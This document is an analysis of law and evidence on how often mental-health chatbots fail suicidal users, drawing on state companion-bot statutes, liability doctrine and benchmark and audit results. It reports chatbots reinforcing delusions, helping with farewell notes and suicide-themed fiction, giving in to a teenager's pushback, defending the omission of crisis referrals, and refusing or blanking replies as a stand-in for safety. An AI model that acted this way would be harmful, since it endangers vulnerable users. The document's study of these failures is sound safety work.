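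A trial that could measure *b* would have to be very large. If 1% of people at risk would attempt suicide during the trial without help, and 0.9% would with a chatbot, researchers would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even finding people who mention suicide takes effort. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* tested a wellness chatbot that passes suicidal disclosures to people. For the second phase, the researchers recruited only adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety because they expected too few disclosures otherwise.

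The other input, *d*, is no better known. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review identified 22 types of harm, but the reviewers acknowledged that it is still unclear how often chatbots flatter users, show bias or make false statements, or how these behaviors affect users.

The most direct evidence about suicide comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it was "solely responsible for me not taking my own life." The survey did not ask about this, so others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

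Miers and Yeh rely on this survey, but it can't support a numerical estimate of the benefit. Only people who had used Replika for more than a month could take part, so it left out those who felt worse and quit before then, as well as anyone who had died. There was no comparison group, and respondents can't know what they would have done if they had talked to nobody. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias. They also describe the result both as halting suicidal thoughts and as preventing attempts, which are very different outcomes.

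The survey also dates from late 2021, when Replika combined generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. The survey is reasonable evidence that a companion chatbot can help some suicidal people, but it provides no basis for estimating how many the chatbot harms.

### The antidepressant precedent

Antidepressants are a precedent for keeping a treatment in use even though it can make suicidal thoughts more likely. In short trials in children and adolescents, about 4% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with about 2% on placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* reports that the FDA's analysis found a relative risk of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in those trials died by suicide. In 2004 the FDA kept the drugs on the market but required a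 boxed warning, its most serious kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

The break-even rule would have led to a different decision, because the drugs did net harm when judged only by suicidal thoughts and behaviour in those trials. FDA kept them on the market because they can relieve depression and because doctors can watch patients closely in the first weeks. The precedent therefore supports a broader principle, that some added danger can be acceptable in exchange for benefits of another kind. A chatbot company might similarly argue that comfort for millions of lonely people outweighs a few more suicide attempts, but that argument is harder to accept for a product that no doctor prescribes or monitors.

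Researchers still dispute what the warning did. According to a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, the FDA wanted doctors and families to monitor young patients, not to avoid the drugs, but some evidence suggests that prescriptions fell substantially. *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* links that fall to a rise in suicidal events among people with severe depression, and describes two patients whose refusal of antidepressants may have put them in more danger. The risk was real, but if this account is right, the warning led to more harm than the risk did.

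*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) concludes that the warning was justified and criticizes the research that blames it for suicides. Much of that research compares national trends in prescriptions and deaths, which can't show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. The Australian paper makes a similar criticism of the best-known study, which linked a 22% fall in prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide.

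Regulators of antidepressants had placebo-controlled trials, prescription records and death records, and experts still disagree about whether the warning on those drugs saved lives. A regulator who put a similar warning on chatbots would have less evidence, and there would be no prescriber to read the warning. The antidepressant dispute is a reason to measure a restriction's effects once it is in place, instead of assuming that caution is harmless.

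### Who is helped and who is harmed

Weighing the suicide attempts a chatbot prevents against those it causes treats them as interchangeable, but they happen to different people. If a man dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages him, the comfort it gave 20 strangers does not reduce his mother's loss.

Defenders reply that vaccines and surgery also harm patients at a known rate. Before anyone is harmed, each patient has a better chance with the treatment than without it, so each has reason to want it. This is a good reply when nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed, but it fails for children, who can't consent to the risk, and when a recognizable group bears most of the risk.

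Suppose 90% of the example service's at-risk conversations are with depressed users and go wrong 0.5% of the time, while 10% are with users who have psychosis and go wrong 8% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.25%, well below the break-even rate of 4.8%. With the same invented values of *b* and *d*, the service would prevent a net total of about 63 attempts a year among depressed users and cause a net total of about 5 among users with psychosis. The rule doesn't require a regulator to accept this trade-off. The regulator could require the service to prevent at least as many attempts as it causes within each group, and require the company to restrict or redesign it for any group in which it doesn't.

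### The people most at risk

The trials provide the least evidence about the people for whom failure is most dangerous. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a hospital pilot that had no incidents, but the pilot was supervised and excluded high-risk patients, such as those with active psychosis. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials in students, found reductions in anxiety but cautions against treating them as evidence that chatbots are sufficient for crisis care. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that most studies of young people seeking treatment have been too small to show whether chatbots work.

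If *b* is zero for people in acute crisis, their break-even failure rate is also zero, however much the chatbot helps everyone else. The usual reply is that a lack of evidence doesn't show there is no benefit, and that few randomized trials have tested crisis lines either. A regulator who thought *b* equally likely to be 0.1 points or zero could use the average, 0.05, which gives a break-even rate of about 2.4%. A regulator who required proof of benefit first would allow no failures.

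The comparison with crisis lines is limited because a counsellor can send help when talking isn't enough. GAO reports that experts think it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care. Miers and Yeh also want people in acute crisis to have traditional care, so the two sides are closer here than their arguments about liability suggest. A company could let its chatbot keep talking with people who are sad or lonely and, without ending the conversation, offer a human counsellor to anyone in immediate danger. The company would then rely on unproven benefit mainly for users who refused the offer and those whose danger the chatbot missed.

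## The view that law should require procedures and reports, not a rate

Nobody has yet measured how much good or harm a chatbot's reply does, so most legislators who want to regulate chatbots now have written laws that don't depend on that measurement. These laws require a company to have a protocol for users in crisis, refer them to a helpline and disclose that the chatbot is an AI. In most states, the company must also report on its protocol every year. None of these laws sets a failure rate above which the company must change or withdraw its chatbot.

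Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that no federal law governed AI systems at that point. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order cannot override state laws as an act of Congress can.

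### California's SB 243

Many of the 2026 laws follow California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any AI system that gives human-like replies and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. This definition arguably includes general-purpose chatbots, which medical-device law leaves out.

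A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

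A company with no protocol plainly breaks this law. It is less clear whether a company breaks it when a reasonable protocol misses one suicidal user. A court could read the law as requiring a referral for every user who expresses suicidal thoughts, which would allow no misses, or as requiring only that the company maintain the protocol, which would set no limit on them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under the first reading, if the example service missed 780 users a year and all of them proved an injury, the company would owe at least $780,000.

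From July 2027, companies must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describing their protocols. The report may contain nothing else, so a company cannot use it to disclose how many suicidal users it missed.

According to a July 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. Companies would also have needed regular outside audits and had to publish a summary of the findings. Legislators removed the reporting and audit requirements. The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but not to report the measurement.

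In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported and which brought back audits. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases or substantially changes a companion chatbot, and to take measures that reasonably reduce them. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

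The first audits are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards, but the law sets no pass mark. The public will see only a high-level summary. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, apparently from January 2027, although most of the replacements start in July. Children in California may go without the old break reminders for those six months unless companies keep them voluntarily.

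### New York and the laws of 2026

New York's companion law was the first of these laws to take effect, on November 5, 2025. A company must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). It must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

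| State | Standard for detecting danger | Yearly report | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "Reasonable efforts" | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California (SB 243) | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | To a state office, which posts the data | Injured users can sue |
| Oregon | "Evidence-based methods" for detection | Posted online | Injured users can sue |
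| Washington | A detection protocol | Posted online | Injured users can sue |
| Colorado | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | To the attorney general, who may demand further metrics | Attorney general |

Oregon's law is the most specific about what must happen after a chatbot first refers a user to a helpline. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot intervenes if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that only repeated the helpline number would probably not comply.

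Oregon defines a companion more narrowly than California does. The chatbot must be designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. A chatbot that does only two of these is not covered. New York's definition has the same three parts, so a company that stopped its chatbot from asking anyone unprompted emotional questions, to obey the state's new law on minors, might also escape the older law's duty to have a crisis protocol. NPR found that some of the 2026 laws contain language exempting most of the popular chatbots, and that technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the bills. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid much of this problem by covering chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not they simulate a relationship.

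Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest to a standard for the chatbot's behaviour. According to Tobey and colleagues, it requires a crisis protocol and also bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Since any large language model is capable of a harmful reply, a literal reading would bar companies from offering minors any companion chatbot built on one. A court might instead ask how likely the harmful interaction was, and would then have to decide what probability makes it foreseeable.

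### What "evidence-based" means

Nearly a dozen states require companies to detect suicidal thoughts, and several require evidence-based methods, but legislators did not define "evidence-based". In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knows of no highly accurate or universally validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. She also notes that none of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. The California and Oregon statutes also do not specify how confident a system must be that a user is suicidal before it makes a referral.

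Hanson describes a test in which a user said they had been wondering about death, "but not how or when it would happen." The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Its maker could still show that it had a protocol that worked whenever a user stated a suicide plan.

Colorado has tried to define the term. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require a method that researchers have validated and tested for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the method detects, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. The draft sets no minimum for either, so a company could argue that a method qualifies even if it missed half the people at risk in tests.

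The draft's examples of suitable methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death. Both were designed around direct questions, whereas a scanner looks for hints in a conversation and may be far less sensitive. A company that borrows a scale's categories should therefore still have to validate its own scanner.

### The case for leaving out a number

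Supporters of the procedural approach can argue that a legal limit would be easy to game. If the law allowed failures in 0.1% of at-risk conversations, a company could count only users who state a plan outright, because chatbots handle them best. It could also send a helpline number to everyone who sounds sad, which would lower its count of missed risks but drive people away. And a company that met the limit would have little legal reason to improve further.

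The science is also too unsettled to justify any particular rate. The limits calculated from device standards vary a hundredfold depending on how likely a failure is to lead to death, which is unknown, and crisis lines have never measured how often they miss a suicidal caller. A legislature that wrote 0.1% into law would be guessing, and might take years to correct a mistake. A company can write a crisis protocol, train its model to follow it and publish a helpline number without knowing what failure rate is tolerable.

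The most persuasive argument for this view is that reports can supply the evidence for a later limit. In 2021, US car regulators ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but did not set a permitted crash rate. The regulators warn that those reports are not adjusted for miles driven, so the public can't use them alone to compare companies' crash rates. Chatbot reports will have the same weakness if they count failures without stating how much each chatbot was used.

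Parents who campaigned in Colorado object that procedural duties are too weak. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they want legislators to strengthen the wording of the state's law, which requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harm to minors and "technically feasible" ones against sexual content. NetChoice (2026), a trade group representing companies, asked Colorado for flexible compliance standards but also for objective safety criteria, since a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

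How strictly a state enforces a procedural law also affects how many failures it tolerates. Colorado's attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt to the new rules. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce wants the rules to confirm that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected problems, not isolated errors. If Colorado agreed, companies could usually expect no penalty for an occasional failure, though they still wouldn't know how many failures count as systemic.

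### How courts set a limit afterwards

Even where no statute sets a failure rate, a company can be liable for a failure. Under the law of negligence, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

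Suppose a better scanner costing $2 million a year would cut the example service's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, preventing 39 failures a year. Suppose also that a court values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a death, the scanner prevents an expected loss of about $500,000 a year. If one in 100 does, it prevents about $5 million. A company that declined to buy the scanner would be negligent only in the second case.

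Juries rarely do the arithmetic, but they have to compare the cost of the next improvement with the harm it would prevent. The implied limit is the failure rate at which the cost becomes greater than the harm prevented. Unlike a number written into a statute, this limit falls as safeguards get cheaper.

Product liability law in many US states applies a similar test. A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. To prove this, a family might show that a competitor's chatbot recognizes gradual signs of crisis, or that the company had tested a safer version and shelved it. Once one company proves that a lower failure rate is practical, others will find higher rates harder to defend. Some courts still have to decide whether a chatbot's words count as a product.

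Colorado's August draft uses this reasoning for its duty to keep sexual content from minors. Officials would consider whether other companies already use a comparable safeguard, whether available technology could substantially reduce the risk, and whether the company could have redesigned the chatbot or decided not to offer it. Regulators could ask the same questions about suicide protocols before anyone dies.

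Following a crisis-protocol law does not necessarily protect a company from such claims. California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 both leave a company's other legal duties in place. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* argues that the right to sue moves companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay." Miers and Yeh's warning applies here because a company may also try to avoid paying by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide.

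Liability is an unreliable way to limit failures. A court considers one user's case, usually after a grave injury, and may never learn how many similar conversations went wrong. The plaintiff has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is especially hard when the chatbot's failure was to miss a risk. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms, but Character.AI settled several in January 2026. A settlement leaves no ruling on what a reasonable company would have done, so companies could go years without learning what limit they must meet.

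### What a count of referrals leaves out

In the meantime, the yearly reports may make services look safer than they are. Two hypothetical services the size of the example service each have 78,000 conversations a year in which a user is suicidal. Service A detects 95% of these conversations. Service B detects only half, but it also sends helpline numbers to many people who don't need them.

| Yearly total | Service A | Service B |
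|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 74,100 | 39,000 |
| False alarms | 20,000 | 55,100 |
| Referrals reported | 94,100 | 94,100 |
| Missed risks | 3,900 | 39,000 |

The two would report the same number of referrals under California's or Oregon's law, although B misses ten times as many people. A rise in referrals from one year to the next would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that detection had improved, that more users were in danger, or that the scanner had started mistakenly flagging song lyrics.

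Colorado's August draft would also require companies to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. That share would be 79% for Service A and 41% for Service B, which would show the difference between them. But a chatbot that referred only people who announced an immediate plan could score nearly 100% while missing everyone else at risk.

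Under the draft, companies would also explain how they identify and measure missed detections, and provide the metrics they use. They could choose the metrics and would not have to meet a pass mark. Colorado issued a revised draft in October and held a hearing on it later that month. The privacy group EPIC, which had joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules, testified at the hearing.

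The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has asked companies for some of the information that the state reports leave out. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release, and how they reduce those effects, especially on children. It also asked how they design characters, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits and use personal information. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting a company of breaking the law. The answers could show whether companies already measure their failure rates, but a one-off study can't replace regular reports.

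### The figures a report would need

A regulator could calculate the residual failure rate from three numbers. Let *D* be the at-risk conversations that the company's system detected, *F* the detected conversations that still went wrong, and *M* the at-risk conversations that the system missed. Then

failure rate = (*M* + *F*) / (*D* + *M*)

If Service A responded badly in 100 of the conversations it detected, its failure rate would be 4,000 out of 78,000, or about 5.1%. The number of referrals and the share that were correct give a rough value for *D*, but not for *M* or *F*.

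To estimate *F*, clinicians would have to read a sample of detected conversations and judge the replies. *M* is harder to estimate because the company has to look for dangerous conversations that its system missed. Service A's 3,900 missed conversations would be hidden among about 260 million ordinary ones, or one in every 67,000. Clinicians reading a random sample would find almost none of them. The company could instead run a second, more sensitive scanner, have clinicians read many of the conversations it marks and some it doesn't, and then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

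The report should count harmful responses separately from missed risks and sort them by severity, since a single combined rate could hide a few replies that encouraged suicide. It should also give a separate rate for false alarms, and results for minors and for each major version of the chatbot. The company should state how many conversations the clinicians read and how often they agreed, so outsiders can judge how much to trust the estimate.

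Colorado could probably require all this without a new law. Its Chatbot Safety Act lets the attorney general demand any additional metrics needed to determine the "efficacy and reliability" of a company's safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. California would have to amend SB 243 first, because that law limits companies' reports to referrals and protocols.

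## How often chatbots fail in tests and in real use

Researchers and companies have measured some of what the state reports leave out. The failure rates they found range from 0.015% to more than 50%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between chatbots, but more comes from differences in which conversations they examined, what they counted as a failure and what total they divided the failures by.

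### How the tests work

Early tests mostly used isolated questions. In 2025, RAND researchers asked leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide. PsyPost's *ai chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds* reports that the chatbots answered intermediate-risk questions inconsistently, and that ChatGPT kept giving an outdated helpline number. In another 2025 test, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for crisis response, according to Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026). Companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

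Newer tests use whole conversations. One language model simulates a user in distress and talks with the chatbot, and a second scores the transcript against criteria that clinicians helped to write. Researchers can run tens of thousands of these conversations without endangering anyone. They also know from the start what danger each simulated user is in, which nobody knows about a real user.

The largest such test comes from Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. It scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

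*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions by changing how the teenager behaved, such as whether they agreed to tell a parent. A language model scored the resulting 32,555 conversations, each up to 20 exchanges long, on 22 safety criteria.

A third test, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), ran 25 models through 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side in advance, and each conversation had its own list of things a good reply should do.

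### Encouragement is rare, but missed signs are common

Transluce found almost no instances in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest models still reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for the earlier GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Many of the simulated users were difficult edge cases, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary users. The models faced the same simulated users, though, so their rates, which ranged from 2% to 36%, can still be compared. A company whose model had a rate near 36% would struggle to argue in court that a lower rate was impractical.

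Simulated users with psychosis or mania also drew the most worrying replies in SIM-VAIL, a test by researchers from several universities, Microsoft and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 kinds of simulated user, and scored the replies for 13 kinds of risk. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least worrying replies. A single failure rate for all "mental health conversations" would hide these differences between conditions.

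Missed risks are much more common than encouragement. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 225 of 435 cases, or 52%. They then repeated the test after telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. Failures across all criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures to discourage emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the rate for indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%, since such an instruction does little about a danger the chatbot hasn't recognized.

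The scoring makes the average conversation look worse than it was. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version, even if it handled the other eight well. The judge also could not give a partial pass for indirect suicide risk, though it could on most other criteria. Where the researchers compared individual versions, chatbots without the added instruction failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted an offer of outside help and 23.7% when the teenager declined, both about half the headline rate.

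The rates below are recent results from the same test for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They cover the 14 criteria for acute danger, which include suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders and abuse.

| Model | Company | Failure rate, no added instruction | Failure rate, told the user is a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 23.0% | 18.1% |
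| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 26.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 52.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 56.4% | 34.8% |

The instruction cut Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate by more than half and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by almost half, but it had less effect on OpenAI's models. A regulator who tested the models only without the instruction would therefore rank them in the wrong order for a service that verifies ages and tells the model when a user is a minor.

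### Recognizing danger without acting on it

A chatbot can recognize a crisis and still respond inadequately. Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the danger, it left out at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting the person help, such as naming a particular crisis service. Even the best model did so in 15.9%.

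VERA-MH, which also tests chatbots with simulated suicidal users, has produced similar results. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) presents it as an open-source framework that anyone can apply. Rein and colleagues note that a later study by several of VERA-MH's developers found the same gap between recognizing a crisis and acting on it.

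Nine of the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested save the reasoning text they generate before a reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when that text did not identify the danger as a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not include a plan for every required action, and 14% when it did both. The cases in which a chatbot identifies the risk may also be easier, so planning may reduce failures less than these figures suggest.

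The omissions don't seem to come mainly from a lack of ability. Rein and colleagues showed models their own incomplete replies next to fuller ones. In cases accounting for 85% of the score the models had lost, they could pick out the fuller reply when given the clinicians' criterion, but did not choose it as the better message when asked without the criterion. When the missing step was about getting the person help, 39.4% of the models' written justifications explicitly defended leaving it out. The researchers leave open whether the clinicians or the models have the better standard.

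The 35.3% figure also depends heavily on how failure is defined. A closer look at 200 of the incomplete conversations found that the chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, usually a crisis line or an emergency service, and none in the other 5.5%. If failure means leaving a person with no route to help, the rate among recognized crises is about 1.9%.

A definition that counts every refusal as safe can also hide failures, because blank replies would pass. One model in the same test returned a blank reply in 7.5% of all conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

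### Long conversations and requests that look like tasks

Danger is harder to detect when it emerges gradually. The company mpathic tested six models on 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs, and that their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. The models did worse on eating disorders, where a request for a very strict diet can look like self-discipline. AI developers pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has reasons both to find problems and to stay on good terms with its clients.

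Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for suicide risk. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough, according to GeekWire. So which model ranks as safer depends on how heavily the scorer weighs missed risks against harmful responses.

The evidence that length itself causes failures is weaker. Rein and colleagues found that models met 68.5% of the weighted criteria in conversations with several turns and 74.2% in single exchanges, but they caution that the longer conversations may have been harder. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers pressed a Gemini model. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement. Another study tested chatbots on users with signs of delusion, and 404 Media reports that the safer models became more cautious as those conversations went on.

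The user's behavior may matter more than the length of the conversation. Mock and colleagues found that when a simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, the failure rate of chatbots without the added instruction rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnosis and 11.9 points for help with dangerous substance use. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about an abusive aunt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether this was post-traumatic stress disorder. The chatbot repeatedly declined to say, but after the teenager complained that it was sending them away, it eventually said the disorder was likely.

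Many of the remaining failures that Transluce found involved requests for practical help, where a model treated the user's situation as a task to complete. Recent models still helped write fiction that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* adds that a single reply increasingly contains both help and harm, such as a suggestion to seek support followed by the text the user asked for. A reviewer who only looks for a helpline would pass that reply even though it is harmful.

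### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT

A company can look at real conversations, which outside testers usually can't. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users and messages showed signs of danger, and published those estimates with an updated model's scores on three sets of hard test cases.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
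| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Compliant replies in tests, previous model | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Compliant replies in tests, updated model | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |

A reply was compliant if it met the company's own written standards for that kind of conversation. The tests for psychosis and mania also covered other severe symptoms. Each set contained more than 1,000 conversations, and an automated system scored the replies.

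The 91% comes from cases the company chose because they were likely to draw bad replies, so that even a good model would have room to improve. The company warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." The remaining 9% is therefore not the failure rate among suicidal users. Applying it to the example service would give 7,020 failures a year, but that figure would not reflect how people actually use chatbots.

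The estimates for real use are more relevant, but they show only how far the failure rate fell, and a regulator would also need to know the starting rate. If 10% of replies to suicidal users had been bad before the update, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%. If 1% had been bad, it would leave 0.35%. Treating these as rates per at-risk conversation, the example service would have 2,730 failures a year in the first case and 273 in the second.

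The hard tests may also overstate progress. On suicide and self-harm, the share of failing replies fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the 65% drop estimated for real use. On psychosis and mania, it fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, but the estimated drop in real use was again 65%. A company that trains a model on a particular kind of hard case should expect a smaller gain among ordinary users.

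Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. All these figures describe a model from 2025, and OpenAI said its estimates of how many users show signs of danger might change substantially as its methods improved. The results for simulated teenagers are more informative about current models, but they don't measure how often real users encounter a failure.

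### The audit of Ash

*Beyond Simulations* describes the most detailed production audit of a therapy chatbot so far examined here, so its method deserves attention.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sampled 20,000 real conversations between Ash and users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can give a user crisis resources, such as the 988 lifeline. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with those resources if it detects suicide or self-harm risk. It counted as a failure if a user mentioned such a risk and neither layer supplied resources.

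To look for failures, the researchers had another language model read every conversation four times. It flagged 800 as possibly containing suicide or self-harm risk. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Two clinical psychologists read the rest and found no such risk in 264. In the other 80 the risk was real, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77. That left three failures, all involving self-harm but not suicide.

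| Denominator | Conversations | Rate with three failures |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the language model | 800 | 0.38% |
| Flagged, minus those the psychologists cleared | 536 | 0.56% |
| Real risks that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues report the first two rates. The third is closest to a failure rate per at-risk conversation if all 456 conversations the classifier flagged involved real risk, which the psychologists did not check. The last row shows the effect of the second layer. The classifier missed about 15% of the risks, and the chatbot then missed about 4% of those.

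The smallest figure, 0.015% of all conversations, is also the least useful for comparing services. At that rate, the example service would have 39,000 failures a year, equal to half of its at-risk conversations. If it instead failed in 0.56% of at-risk conversations, it would have about 440. The results differ so much because people in danger make up a far larger share of Ash's users than of the example service's.

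The three failures were fairly mild. One user typed only the initials "SH" in a final message. Another promised Ash that they would contact someone, but received no helpline number until two sessions later. Ash talked a third user through an urge to self-harm without giving a number, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. A crisis-line supervisor might praise parts of the last two conversations.

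Stamatis and colleagues call 0.38% a lower bound because the psychologists read only conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had missed. Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. If just one in 1,000 of those contained an overlooked risk and no crisis resources, there would be about 19 more failures, and the rate per at-risk conversation would rise from 0.56% to about 4%. The researchers also made the second half of the audit less sensitive. In the September sample, they sent a conversation for review if the model flagged it in at least one of four readings, but in the December sample they required at least three.

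The audit also did not measure harmful responses. If the banner appeared while the chatbot agreed with a user's reasons for dying, the conversation would have counted as a success. The audit did not cover delusions or mania either.

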